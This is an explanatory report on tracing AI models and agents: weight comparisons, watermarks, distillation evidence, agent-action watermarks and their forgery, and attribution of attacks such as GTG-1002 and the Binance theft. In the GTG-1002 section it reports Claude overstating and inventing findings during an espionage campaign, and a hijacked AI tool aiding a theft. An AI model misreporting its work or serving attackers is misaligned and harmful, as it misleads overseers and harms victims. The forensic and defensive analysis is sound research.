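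Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code but said all of it was licensed and labelled, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. A copyright notice in the program that runs a model is good evidence that somebody reused code, but very little evidence of where the weights came from.

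HonestAGI later deleted or lost its GitHub page, which survives in a web archive. Its paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Anonymity matters less than it would for an eyewitness, because both sets of weights were public and anyone could repeat the calculations, though how to interpret the results is a separate question.

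Yoon and colleagues called the chance of such a match between unrelated models extremely low, but they had no sound way to estimate it. Twelve models make only 66 pairs. Even if all 66 pairs had been unrelated and independent, and none had scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, a false-positive rate of about 4% would still be plausible. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, so a curve with dozens of points may contain only a few independent pieces of information. Two curves that rise steadily will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated.

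HonestAGI found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9 within the Qwen family, and describes this range as the natural variation to expect even among models that share infrastructure and methods. If separately trained models from one company can reach 0.9, a correlation of 0.927 might reflect a similar training recipe. Zhang warns that existing tests may wrongly link models trained on similar data, and found that HonestAGI's method did not score perfectly on a public benchmark of known relationships. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different measure. Related models correlated more strongly on average, but their scores overlapped with those of unrelated models.

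A low correlation wouldn't have cleared Huawei either. *AttnDiff* (2026) points out that weight statistics can become unreliable when someone changes a model's structure. The match was suspicious enough to justify a better test. Huawei could also have strengthened its denial with dated checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the first days of training, when a model trained from scratch still has nearly random weights, unlike one built from another model's weights.

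### A stricter comparison of weights

Zhang's own method looks for a direct correspondence between the numbers in two models. It starts with the embedding table, in which every token has a row of $n$ numbers that represent it inside the model. If one model descends from the other, the two tables should still match after the examiner allows for rotated or reordered columns. The test has four steps:

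1. Take the rows for tokens that both models share.
2. Calculate the rotation that best lines up one table with the other.
3. Find the reordering of columns that agrees best with this rotation, and score the agreement. The score, $c$, equals $n$ for identical tables.
4. Calculate a limit on how often unrelated models would score as high.

For the last step Zhang uses

$$\ln p \le \ln(n!) - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

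The term $n!$ is the number of possible reorderings. Including it corrects for selecting the best one, just as an examiner has to correct for checking one email against many customers' keys.

In one experiment Zhang took a small Qwen model with 896 columns, discarded its embedding table and trained a new one with a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. With 896 columns, $\ln(n!)$ is about 5,199, so a score below about 102 is no evidence. The score was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens of training and 179.6 after 3.3 billion, by which point the p-value had fallen to $10^{-4750}$. The experiment is somewhat relevant to Pangu, which uses a different tokenizer from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues could only guess that Huawei had reset the embeddings that did not match.

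The method can also reconstruct how someone modified a model. For SOLAR, a model with a documented history, it correctly showed that the developers had stacked the last 24 layers of a Mistral model on top of its first 24. Such a reconstruction is more persuasive than a single similarity score because it consists of many specific claims that other experts can check.

A p-value of $10^{-4750}$ rules out coincidence between independently created weights, but the accusation is less certain than that, because the chance of a mislabelled file is far greater than one in $10^{4750}$. A match can also have an innocent explanation. Zhang trained four models from two random starting points on two datasets. The test linked models with the same starting point, even when they had learned from different data, but did not link models that shared only their data. This answers the objection about similar training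 data, but the test would also link the models of two developers who happened to begin from the same random numbers.

Zhang says that the algorithm cannot tell which of two related models was built from the other, or which two of three related models are closest, so an investigator needs release dates and other records. Zhang ran the test on 25 additional models and reports that it identified every known relationship. One of the 25, Pangu Pro MoE, is listed as a model of "unclear origin".

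An investigator who has no suspected ancestor for an unknown model has to search a whole library, which makes chance matches a bigger concern. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a method suited to such searches, based on the statistical shape of each weight matrix, and tested it on up to 499 models. It assigns an unknown model to the most similar candidate ancestor, even if the true ancestor is not on the list. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related technique and says that accidental matches in large registries need further study. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, a search of 100,000 unrelated models would return about ten false matches.

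### Marks for a chain of contributors

A developer who expects copying can embed a mark in a model's weights before release. Most such marks are designed for a single owner, but many developers may adapt an open model in turn. For example, a company might release a general model that a hospital adapts to medicine and a start-up then adapts to radiology. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a mark that each contributor can add without destroying the earlier ones.

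Each contributor has a private key and a message, 32 bits long in most of the tests. For every bit, the key picks out a group of weights and gives each weight a plus or minus sign, $\phi_{ij}$. The software adds them up:

$$z_r=\sum \phi_{ij}W_{ij}$$

A positive total stands for 1 and a negative total for 0. If the total has the wrong sign or is too close to zero, the software slightly adjusts some of the weights until the total clears a fixed margin. It changes only weights that matter to the model's behaviour and that compression is unlikely to disturb. It also repeats the message in many matrices.

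To check a claim, an examiner needs the suspect weights, the contributor's key and the claimed message, but not the original model or the other contributors' keys. The examiner recalculates the totals and combines the copies of each bit in a vote where larger totals count for more. Each key selects its own weights and signs, so a new mark disturbs the old ones only slightly.

Zhang, Xu and Zhu put three models from Meta's older OPT family through three rounds of fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical text, adding a mark before the first round and after each one. They recovered all four marks in full every time. An earlier method, EmMark, did no better than chance after the first round. They then damaged marked models in other ways, including quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. The final column of the table gives the probability that a wrong key would match at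 least as many bits, assuming each bit has a 50% chance of matching.

| Change to the model | Bits recovered from the weakest mark | Chance of an equal match by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of fine-tuning | 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 8-bit quantisation | 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 4-bit quantisation | 29 of 32 | 1 in 780,000 |
| Random removal of 40% of weights | 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
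| Random removal of 60% of weights | 27 of 32 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Fine-tuning at 2,000 times the usual learning rate | 25 of 32 | 1 in 950 |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so the last row is an extreme case. The mark also stayed intact through five lighter kinds of fine-tuning, and twelve contributors could mark the same model. On standard tests, a small model scored 47.5% before any marking or fine-tuning and 47.3% at the end of the chain.

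These results are good, but the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of Pangu's size. Nobody in these tests converted a model to a different architecture, which is what HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing. LineageMark also can't be used when the suspect model is available only through a company's service and the examiner can't obtain the weights.

### False claims of ownership

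A mark that survives damage may still be poor evidence if an invalid key can also appear to detect it. For each method, Zhang, Xu and Zhu tried 50 invalid keys against each of four marks, accepting a claim when at least 24 of the 32 bits matched. With ELLMark, another earlier method, 176 of the 200 false claims succeeded. With LineageMark, only one succeeded, a rate of 0.5%, although with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 2.8%. Random bits would produce 24 or more matches about 0.35% of the time, so one false acceptance in 200 is about what chance would produce.

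That rate applies to a single key chosen in advance. Among 1,000 candidate keys, three or four would pass by chance. A dishonest accuser who can choose the evidence after seeing the suspect model is therefore a serious problem, and not only for LineageMark. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) that an accuser could produce convincing evidence against independently trained models under several common schemes, whose designers had mostly worried about dishonest suspects.

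The remedy is to register a mark before any dispute. The developer gives a third party a dated hash of the key, the message, the detection program and the pass threshold, along with a hash of the marked weights. The first hash ties the developer to one key without revealing it. Trigger questions need to be registered in the same way. A fingerprint that nobody planted has no key to register, but the developer can still deposit a hash of the weights and commit to a comparison method in advance.

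Registration proves that a mark existed by a certain date, but not that whoever registered it built the model, since anyone can download an open model and mark the copy. If the first company's release contains only its own mark and the rival's model contains both, the rival probably started from the first company's model. LineageMark doesn't determine the order in which marks were added, so this conclusion depends on having dated copies of both models.

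### Training on another model's answers

Weight comparisons do not detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The student may start with its own weights and receive only text from the teacher. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but disputes arise when a competitor distils a model in breach of its terms of use.

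If the teacher watermarks its text, a student trained on that text can pick up a faint version of the watermark. With enough of the text, the student learns to favour green-list tokens in the same contexts as the teacher.

The 2024 paper *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* named the effect and demonstrated it with a Llama model fine-tuned on instructions and answers written by another Llama model. To look for the trace, the examiner gives the fine-tuned model, or student, watermarked passages and counts how often the next token it predicts is green, discounting repeats as in the ordinary green-list test. When the examiner had the student's weights, the p-value was below 1 in 100,000 even with only 5% of the training text watermarked.

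In a later study, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues found that a developer could distill another model, keep the benefit, and still remove the inherited watermark. The absence of a watermark therefore does not rule out distillation. A detected watermark can also have an innocent explanation, because people post watermarked answers online and a developer who collects web pages will collect some of them.

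Without a watermark, an accuser might point out that the student writes like the teacher, but this is weaker evidence. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained classifiers to tell closely related models apart by their outputs, and for some pairs the classifiers did only modestly better than guessing. If two sibling models share a style, that style can't show which of them was the teacher.

Anthropic used a different kind of evidence in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based the attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

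This evidence can help identify who sent the questions, which an inherited watermark cannot do, but it is weaker evidence of how the answers were used. The volume and pattern of the requests may make training the most likely purpose, especially when there are millions of them, but a laboratory could also send 150,000 questions to compare a competitor's model with its own. Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The strongest case would combine account records with a registered watermark that appears in the student model, and with training records from the accused laboratory if a court could obtain them.

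### Ancestry and responsibility

Building one model from another is not necessarily theft. Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that lets others modify it and sell the result if they keep the required notices. If Huawei did start from Qwen, its main wrongs would be any missing notices and its denial that it had used Qwen.

In a security incident, a model's ancestry is even weaker evidence of who is responsible. Suppose investigators find an agent's weights on a rented server and prove that they were derived from Qwen. Alibaba was not necessarily involved in the attack, and neither was whoever fine-tuned the model if they published it, because anyone could then have downloaded it. To learn who ran the agent, investigators would need evidence about the server, such as rental payments, login records and the operator's instructions to the agent.

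## Watermarks carried by an agent's actions

An investigator may have only a list of an agent's actions, without any text to test or model weights to compare. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, of which 82.8% showed outsiders only the agent's final actions.

*Agent Guide* (2025), presented as the first watermark for agents' behaviour, biases an agent toward a secret set of choices, much as the green-list scheme biases a model toward certain words. This bias may lead the agent to choose worse actions. When Huang and colleagues tried a watermark of this kind in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent's success rate fell from 89.5% to 78.8%.

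### Letting a secret key choose

AgentMark, which Huang and colleagues published in January 2026, is meant to avoid this drawback. At each step, the agent lists its possible actions and gives each a probability. The software then draws an action from these probabilities in a way that looks random but depends on a secret key and the context, such as the agent's recent actions and what it has just read.

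Suppose an agent is researching a company and has two equally good search tools, A and B. For each search, the software combines the key with the context to simulate a coin toss, and the agent uses A for heads and B for tails. Over many searches it uses each tool about half the time, as it would have without the watermark. An examiner with the key can repeat the tosses and compare the results with the tool choices in the log.

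Suppose the log has six steps. In two of them, logging in and saving the report, only one tool would work, so the key couldn't affect the choice. Steps like these add no evidence, however many the log contains. In the other four, the agent's choices all match the key. If an unmarked agent had an even chance of matching at each of these steps, it would match all four 1 time in 16, so the match is weak evidence of a watermark. The chance would fall to 1 in 1,024 with ten matching free choices and to about 1 in a million with twenty.

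Free choices are rarely this even. If the options have probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_n$, the software first picks a group containing the top $k$ options, with probability

$$q_k = k\,(p_k - p_{k+1})$$

where $p_{n+1}=0$. The key then chooses evenly within that group. Option $i$ belongs to every group from $k=i$ upward, so its total chance is

$$\sum_{k=i}^{n} \frac{q_k}{k} = \sum_{k=i}^{n}(p_k-p_{k+1}) = p_i$$

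which is the probability it started with. If the agent gives A 90% and B 10%, the group contains only A 80% of the time, and the step carries no mark. The other 20% of the time the key tosses its coin. Only one step in five then provides evidence, so the examiner needs a log about five times as long.

This guarantee covers the probabilities the agent reports, which may not match how it would normally choose. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, a user asks to book a ticket, the agent assigns a 12% probability to checking in, and the key selects that option. An agent that took the option it rated most probable would not have checked in.

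Huang and colleagues found that the watermark barely reduced performance. The marked agent's success rates were 89.3% in ALFWorld and 59.7% on ToolBench, a set of tasks that use real web services, each 0.2 percentage points below the unmarked agent's. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRo-Mark*, measured a larger drop when they compared AgentMark with their own design. Across 300 tasks, the share of answers that fulfilled the request fell from 64.3% to 55%. They had an interest in the result, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

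### How many choices an identifier needs

Each bit the examiner recovers shows whether a particular selection of the bits in AgentMark's hidden identifier contains an odd or even number of ones. With enough recovered bits, the examiner can solve for the identifier, even if some steps are missing from the log.

The examiner also needs spare bits to check the recovered identifier. With a 128-bit identifier and no spare bits, 60.6% of simulated unmarked logs passed the test. Eight spare bits cut this false-positive rate to 0.4%, and with 14 or more there were no false positives in 1,000 trials.

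An eight-bit identifier can distinguish 256 customers. With eight spare bits, the examiner would need 16. A typical ALFWorld task supplied about 25 bits, but a ToolBench task supplied only about five, so the examiner would have to combine three or four ToolBench tasks. Combining them assumes that the same agent performed them all, which may itself be in dispute.

Other researchers also found that short tasks provide little evidence. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted about 1.4 usable decisions per ToolBench task, compared with 23 to 25 per ALFWorld task. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentMark's published code on ToolBench logs in batches of 20 tasks, and only 23 of the 30 batches had room for a 64-bit identifier.

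The log also has to stay close to the original. Ji and colleagues could not recover the 64-bit identifier from any batch after changing the tool names. Their own watermark, which treats tools with similar descriptions as the same, was still detectable in 49% to 66% of batches after rewording, depending on the model.

Huang and colleagues reworded what the agent had read without changing the facts, and could recover the hidden bits from only 16.8% of marked steps. An investigator could face this problem even if nobody tampered with the text, for example when Codex has shortened a long conversation. If the key depends on the original text, the investigator can no longer repeat the draw.

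### Questioning a live agent with LoRo-Mark

LoRo-Mark, published in September 2026, leaves an agent's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Zou and colleagues designed it for disputes in which a company resells somebody else's agent under its own name. The agent's owner, who holds the secret key, tests the suspect service with a special request:

1. The owner writes an ordinary task, such as booking a flight, and uses the key to compute an authentication code for it.
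2. The owner encodes this in details of the task, such as the budget or date, so that the request looks normal.
3. The program around the agent checks every request for a valid code before the model runs. If there is none, the agent works as it would without a watermark.
4. If the code is valid, the agent performs a series of actions that spell out an ownership message, which the owner decodes with the key.

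In the standard setting, the message is 104 bits long and appears three times. With 64 possible actions at each step, one action carries six bits, so the three copies take 52 steps in total. The owner determines each bit by majority vote among the copies.

The reseller may alter the actions before showing them to anyone. When Zou and colleagues replaced 10% of the actions at random, they recovered the message 88% of the time, but replacing 20% lowered the rate to 33.6%. Repeating the message seven times raised these rates to 100% and 91%, but required a series of 122 steps. If the service shows only the beginning of the standard series, the first 18 steps are enough to recover the message because they contain one whole copy.

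Zou and colleagues also tested whether ordinary requests would trigger the forensic response. None of the 10,000 tasks they drew at random from a public collection did. If the true rate of false activation is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 tasks is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.03% for tasks like those sampled. On this evidence alone, a service that handles a million such requests a day could still have up to about 300 false activations daily.

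The length of the code is a better reason to expect fewer false activations, since a request would match a 32-bit code by accident about once in 4.3 billion attempts. However, some tasks have too few details to hold a code that long. When there was room for only 14 bits, Zou and colleagues measured a false-activation rate of 1 in 20,000, close to the expected 1 in 16,384.

A false activation would disrupt a customer's task, but it would not implicate anyone. An unrelated service would be falsely accused only if it produced the right ownership message. Zou and colleagues prove that a forger without the key has almost no chance of guessing it, but their proof does not cover a forger who copies a genuine series made for the same request.

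LoRo-Mark is little help in tracing past actions, because the actions in an incident log carry no mark. A positive test shows that a service uses the owner's agent on the day of the test, but the operator may have switched agents since the incident. The check is also part of the program around the model, so it can't identify the same model running in a different program. If a reseller forwards requests to the owner's servers, the owner could learn as much by sending a distinctive request and looking for it in its own logs.

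### Blaming the wrong owner

Someone might fake an agent watermark to make an innocent owner look responsible, as can happen with text watermarks. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, give the example of a disputed purchase by a shopping agent. The companies that relay the agent's requests may hold logs of many earlier purchases. If the watermark depends only on the key and the context, the same context always favours the same choices, and an observer with enough logs may learn the pattern.

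Their watermark, AgentAnchor, published in October 2026, adds a session number to the calculation. The number is public, but each session gets a new one, so the choices favoured in old sessions don't show which ones the next session will favour. The examiner tests a log by scoring it with the real key and, following An and colleagues, with many random keys. With 999 random keys, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000, which occurs when no random key scores as high as the real one.

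Rahaman and colleagues gave simulated forgers 200 marked logs to learn from and had them alter 50 unmarked logs to implicate the owner. The table shows results for the more successful forger. A forgery "matched" if it passed a test for the owner's identifier. It "identified" the owner if the examiner, without being given a name, would have picked that identifier from 256 possibilities.

| What the watermark depends on, besides the key | Matched the owner | Identified the owner |
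|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Recent actions | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| General meaning of what the agent recently read | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| General meaning and a fresh session number | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| General meaning and a session number the forger had already seen | 44 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The first two rows imitate how AgentMark and the watermark by An and colleagues use context, but they do not test the complete systems. The forgers were also unusually well informed, because the logs they learned from included marked versions of the same tasks.

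On its own, zero identifications in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Rahaman and colleagues also argue mathematically that a forgery should match at most about once in 1,000 attempts if the key is secret and the session number is new. They made 672 such attempts in all, so they could expect up to 0.67 false matches on average, and they found one. This was consistent with the theory, although their target was zero.

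AgentAnchor was less reliable at identifying the owner from a single genuine log. It succeeded with 42 of 50 logs from ALFWorld and 13 of 30 from a simulated online shop. When Rahaman and colleagues combined logs in groups of five, it succeeded with all 16 groups. It never identified the wrong owner from an unaltered log, but it did so 8 times in 2,970 tests on altered ones. Each of those errors had the lowest possible p-value, so they could not be recognized as errors from their p-values.

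A fresh session number does not prevent someone from altering a genuine log. A positive result means the log contains steps by the owner's agent, but other steps may be false. After Rahaman and colleagues inserted extra steps into the ALFWorld logs, AgentAnchor still identified the owner from all ten groups. In the financial adviser case, someone could add the unauthorised transaction to a genuine log, and the watermark might still point to the assistant.

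Ji and colleagues had a similar problem with copied actions. Their strongest setting cut the pass rate for forgeries that used new actions from 100% without the protection to about 1%, but forgeries built from a victim's recorded steps passed 76% to 98% of the time across five models. The researchers describe watermarks as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure".

In *TrajMark*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give coding agents' logs a second mark that is meant to break when someone edits the log. The mark exposed at least 95.5% of single edits to the parts of the log it protects. But they acknowledge that anyone with the key can produce a valid mark for any identifier. A dishonest provider could therefore frame a customer, and outsiders would have to trust the provider. Zeng and colleagues prefer cryptographically protected logs where a trusted party can keep them. Gao and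 colleagues point out that a reseller can remove the provider's signature from a log, in which case a watermark may still identify the agent.

### What an investigator would need

| | AgentMark | LoRo-Mark | AgentAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving record of the incident | Actions, context and reported probabilities | Not needed | Actions, what the agent read, and probabilities |
| Cooperation from the owner or another key holder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
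| Live agent to question | No | Yes | No |
| Trusted session number | No | No | Yes |

AgentMark and AgentAnchor are better suited to investigating a past incident, but both require someone to save the probabilities while the agent is running, because an ordinary list of tool calls is not enough. AgentAnchor's full record takes about 1.2 kilobytes per step, and its watermark adds about 0.01 seconds to a 4.6-second step. The larger obstacles are that the agent's developer needs direct access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and that a marketplace or other trusted party has to issue and record the session numbers.

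As with text watermarks, the owner may have an interest in the result, and a criminal who runs an open model can leave out the watermark.

No provider is known to use AgentMark, LoRo-Mark or AgentAnchor in a live product. Their designers tested them on public benchmarks and in simulations. The real agents that appeared on a German wiki and an Australian government site carried no known watermark.

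## Finding the people behind AI-assisted attacks

Without a watermark, investigators must identify who ran an agent from more ordinary evidence, and how much of it exists depends heavily on where the model ran. People planned and ran the first two attacks described here, unlike some incidents in 2026 in which no person directed the agents. The AI provider discovered one of these attacks and held most of the evidence. In the other, evidence about AI played no visible part in identifying the attackers.

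### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its software agent. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

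A victim normally sees only what reaches its own network. Anthropic could see work on many targets, along with the timing and content of the requests to Claude. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

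Anthropic concluded that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. It based this on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak, thousands of requests arrived at a rate of several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic considered this a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files, since explanations for a human reader would have produced more text.

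The speed is good evidence that nobody was typing the requests one by one, but much weaker evidence for the percentage. Anthropic did not say whether it was counting requests, hours or decisions. In its two worked examples, people account for between 1% and 14% of the working time, a lower range than the 10% to 20% of "total effort" it attributes to them overall. It also acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. If they spent weeks building the program around Claude, or did some of the hacking by hand, that work would be missing from its records and the human share would be higher.

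Claude's statements are not reliable evidence of what happened. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work. If a transcript shows Claude reporting that it broke into a database, investigators still need the database's logs to confirm it. Anthropic did not explain how it confirmed the successful intrusions.

### How far outsiders can check the attribution

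Anthropic gave even less support for its most serious accusation, since it did not explain how it linked the accounts to China or to a government. It described a well-funded, professionally coordinated group that chose targets with intelligence value and apparently passed its access on to other teams. This fits a state agency, but a criminal group that sells access to networks might look much the same. The attackers relied mostly on open-source tools, so analysts had little custom software to match with earlier attacks. In 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, it at least named the kinds of evidence it had used, such as IP addresses.

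The published account also omits technical indicators, such as the IP addresses, domain names and file hashes that security companies often publish so that others can search their own logs. Without them, an organisation that Anthropic did not contact can't check whether the same group attacked it, and outside analysts can't compare the operation with what they know about Chinese hackers.

Anthropic shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, so a few outsiders may have been able to check its conclusions. Withholding indicators can also be justified, because they may show attackers how they were caught. But the public has to take the attribution on trust. The evidence that someone used Claude to break into networks is much stronger than the published evidence that they worked for the Chinese state.

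GTG-1002 is a label for a group whose members Anthropic did not name. Such labels have since multiplied. Malpedia, a reference library on malicious software, links 37 of them to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. News reports often combine the claims that the attackers hijacked an AI tool and that they were North Korean, but the evidence for each is almost entirely separate.

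The first claim comes from Binance, which published an account of the attack on 3 November. Muncaster (2026) summarises it in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*:

- **June:** An engineer installed malicious software after clicking on an advertisement. Binance noticed and replaced the computer.
- **September:** A fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer.
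- **20 October:** The attackers used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two more employees. One of them was the engineer from June.
- **29 October:** From one of these computers, and with credentials stolen from the other, they launched the theft. Binance's wallets sent out the coins within minutes.

This makes the AI tool one step in the attack, but what the model inside it did is unclear. The model may have followed the attackers' instructions, in which case its safeguards failed. Or the attackers may have needed only the tool's access to other employees' computers, and any program with the same access would have worked as well. Muncaster doesn't identify the model or say which of these happened.

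A record of the tool's prompts and tool calls could settle the question, if one survives. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance has also rebuilt the AI tool since the theft, so investigators would need a copy of the old one. In November it hired three security firms, including Google's Mandiant (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*). Their task is to review Binance's security procedures, which may or may not include finding out what the tool did.

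Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the tool was the only new thing about the attack. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that none of the other steps "required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

An earlier case supports this view. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) describes a theft that began with a fake pre-employment test. The attackers could still have used AI for steps that didn't require it, such as writing the recruiter's messages, and the messages alone might not reveal this.

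Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking much easier. His quoted words are about hacking in general, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented them as blaming AI for this theft. They are not evidence that these attackers used a model of their own.

### The evidence against North Korea

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft on 31 October, three days before Binance published its account of the AI tool. Condon (2026) reported in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* that the FBI named a group called TraderTraitor, which it also held responsible for stealing 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The FBI published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses where the group had put the stolen money. That evening President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North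 Korea," but added that investigators might still find that it was.

Two companies that trace cryptocurrency linked the theft to North Korea before the FBI did, in TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* and Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). Most blockchains are public, so these companies could follow the coins without Binance's help. Their agreement with the FBI is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because all three could study the same transactions.

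Tracing the stolen money may also lead to the wrong people. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, who then carry the risk. A pattern that investigators recognise from an earlier theft may therefore be the launderers', and they can have more than one client. The FBI may have had other evidence, such as intercepted messages or servers from earlier attacks, but neither Condon nor Greig reports how it made the connection.

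The fake job interview fits what the FBI had said about TraderTraitor in 2024. This adds only modest support for attributing the attack to the group, because other criminals could have read about the method too.

None of this public evidence depends on the AI tool. If Binance were wrong about the tool's role, the case against North Korea would be about as strong. If investigators recovered the tool's complete logs, they would learn more about how the attackers moved between computers, but might learn nothing about who the attackers were.

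The table compares what each party could see in the two cases.

| | GTG-1002 | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Accounts, requests and Claude's responses, but no work done without Claude | Nothing publicly known; an outside provider's records might show only Binance's own account |
| Victim | Activity on its own systems, but not the attackers' Claude accounts | Employees' computers, the AI tool and the wallet system, except for traces the attackers destroyed |
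| Police | Whatever Anthropic and the victims shared, plus their own intelligence | Whatever Binance shared, movements of the stolen coins, and evidence from earlier thefts |

### Attackers who run their own model

If GTG-1002 had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, no provider could have noticed the requests, banned the accounts or preserved the conversations. The developer who released the weights would have known no more about the attack than anyone else. Each of the roughly 30 targets would have had only its own logs, and might never have learned about the others.

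Some evidence would remain, because attackers still have to connect to their victims, often through rented servers, and thieves have to move the money. If the police seize the attackers' computers, they may find more than a provider could have given them, since the model, the program around it and the transcripts could all be on one disk. The police could also link the disk to the person who had it. But they would have to find that person first, and a provider's account records could have helped them do that.

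Until then, investigators may have to infer from the victim's logs that the attacker used AI at all. Brucato and Clark (2026), of the security company Sysdig, did this in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. On 28 November 2025 an intruder entered an organisation's Amazon cloud account with credentials left in public storage, and gained administrator access within eight minutes. Brucato and Clark had no records from the intruder's side, so they faced the same difficulty as if the intruder had run a model privately.

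They noticed several signs of AI, and the logs contained another that they listed without comment, a session called "claude-session". Each of the signs could have another explanation:

| Sign of AI | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Administrator access within eight minutes | Scripts prepared in advance |
| Code with comments and thorough error handling | A careful programmer |
| Attempts to enter accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321 | Example numbers left in copied code |
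| A link to an Anthropic code repository that does not exist | A placeholder that nobody filled in |
| A session named "claude-session" | A name anyone could type, perhaps to mislead |

The non-existent repository is probably the best evidence that a language model wrote the script. Language models often invent plausible addresses, while a person who wants to download code has little reason to make one up. But a comment in the script reads download the code "if exists", and the script continues if the download fails, so a person may have written the address as a placeholder.

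Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose investigators start with even odds that the intruder used AI, and each of the five signs is twice as likely if the intruder did. If the signs are independent, the odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. But a single copied script could account for the tidy code, the odd account numbers and the missing repository. If those three count as one sign, the odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%. These figures are invented, and investigators would have to measure the real ones by comparing attacks known to involve AI with attacks known not to.

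### What kind of AI use the logs support

Brucato and Clark thought the intruder had used language models to write code, automate the search of the victim's systems and make decisions during the attack. The evidence that the intruder used them to write code is fairly good. The evidence that they made decisions is weaker, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the scripts and then decided when to run each one.

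Speed does little to distinguish these possibilities. The intruder uploaded three versions of the malicious code, aimed at different users, before gaining administrator access. An agent reacting to each result could adapt this quickly, but so could a skilled person using a chatbot. The Binance thieves also moved their money quickly, through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. Greig reports that Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, nevertheless judged that the laundering was probably done by ordinary automation under human supervision, not by an AI agent. Better evidence of an agent would be a long series of varied commands, each of which depended on the previous result and followed it faster than a person could read it.

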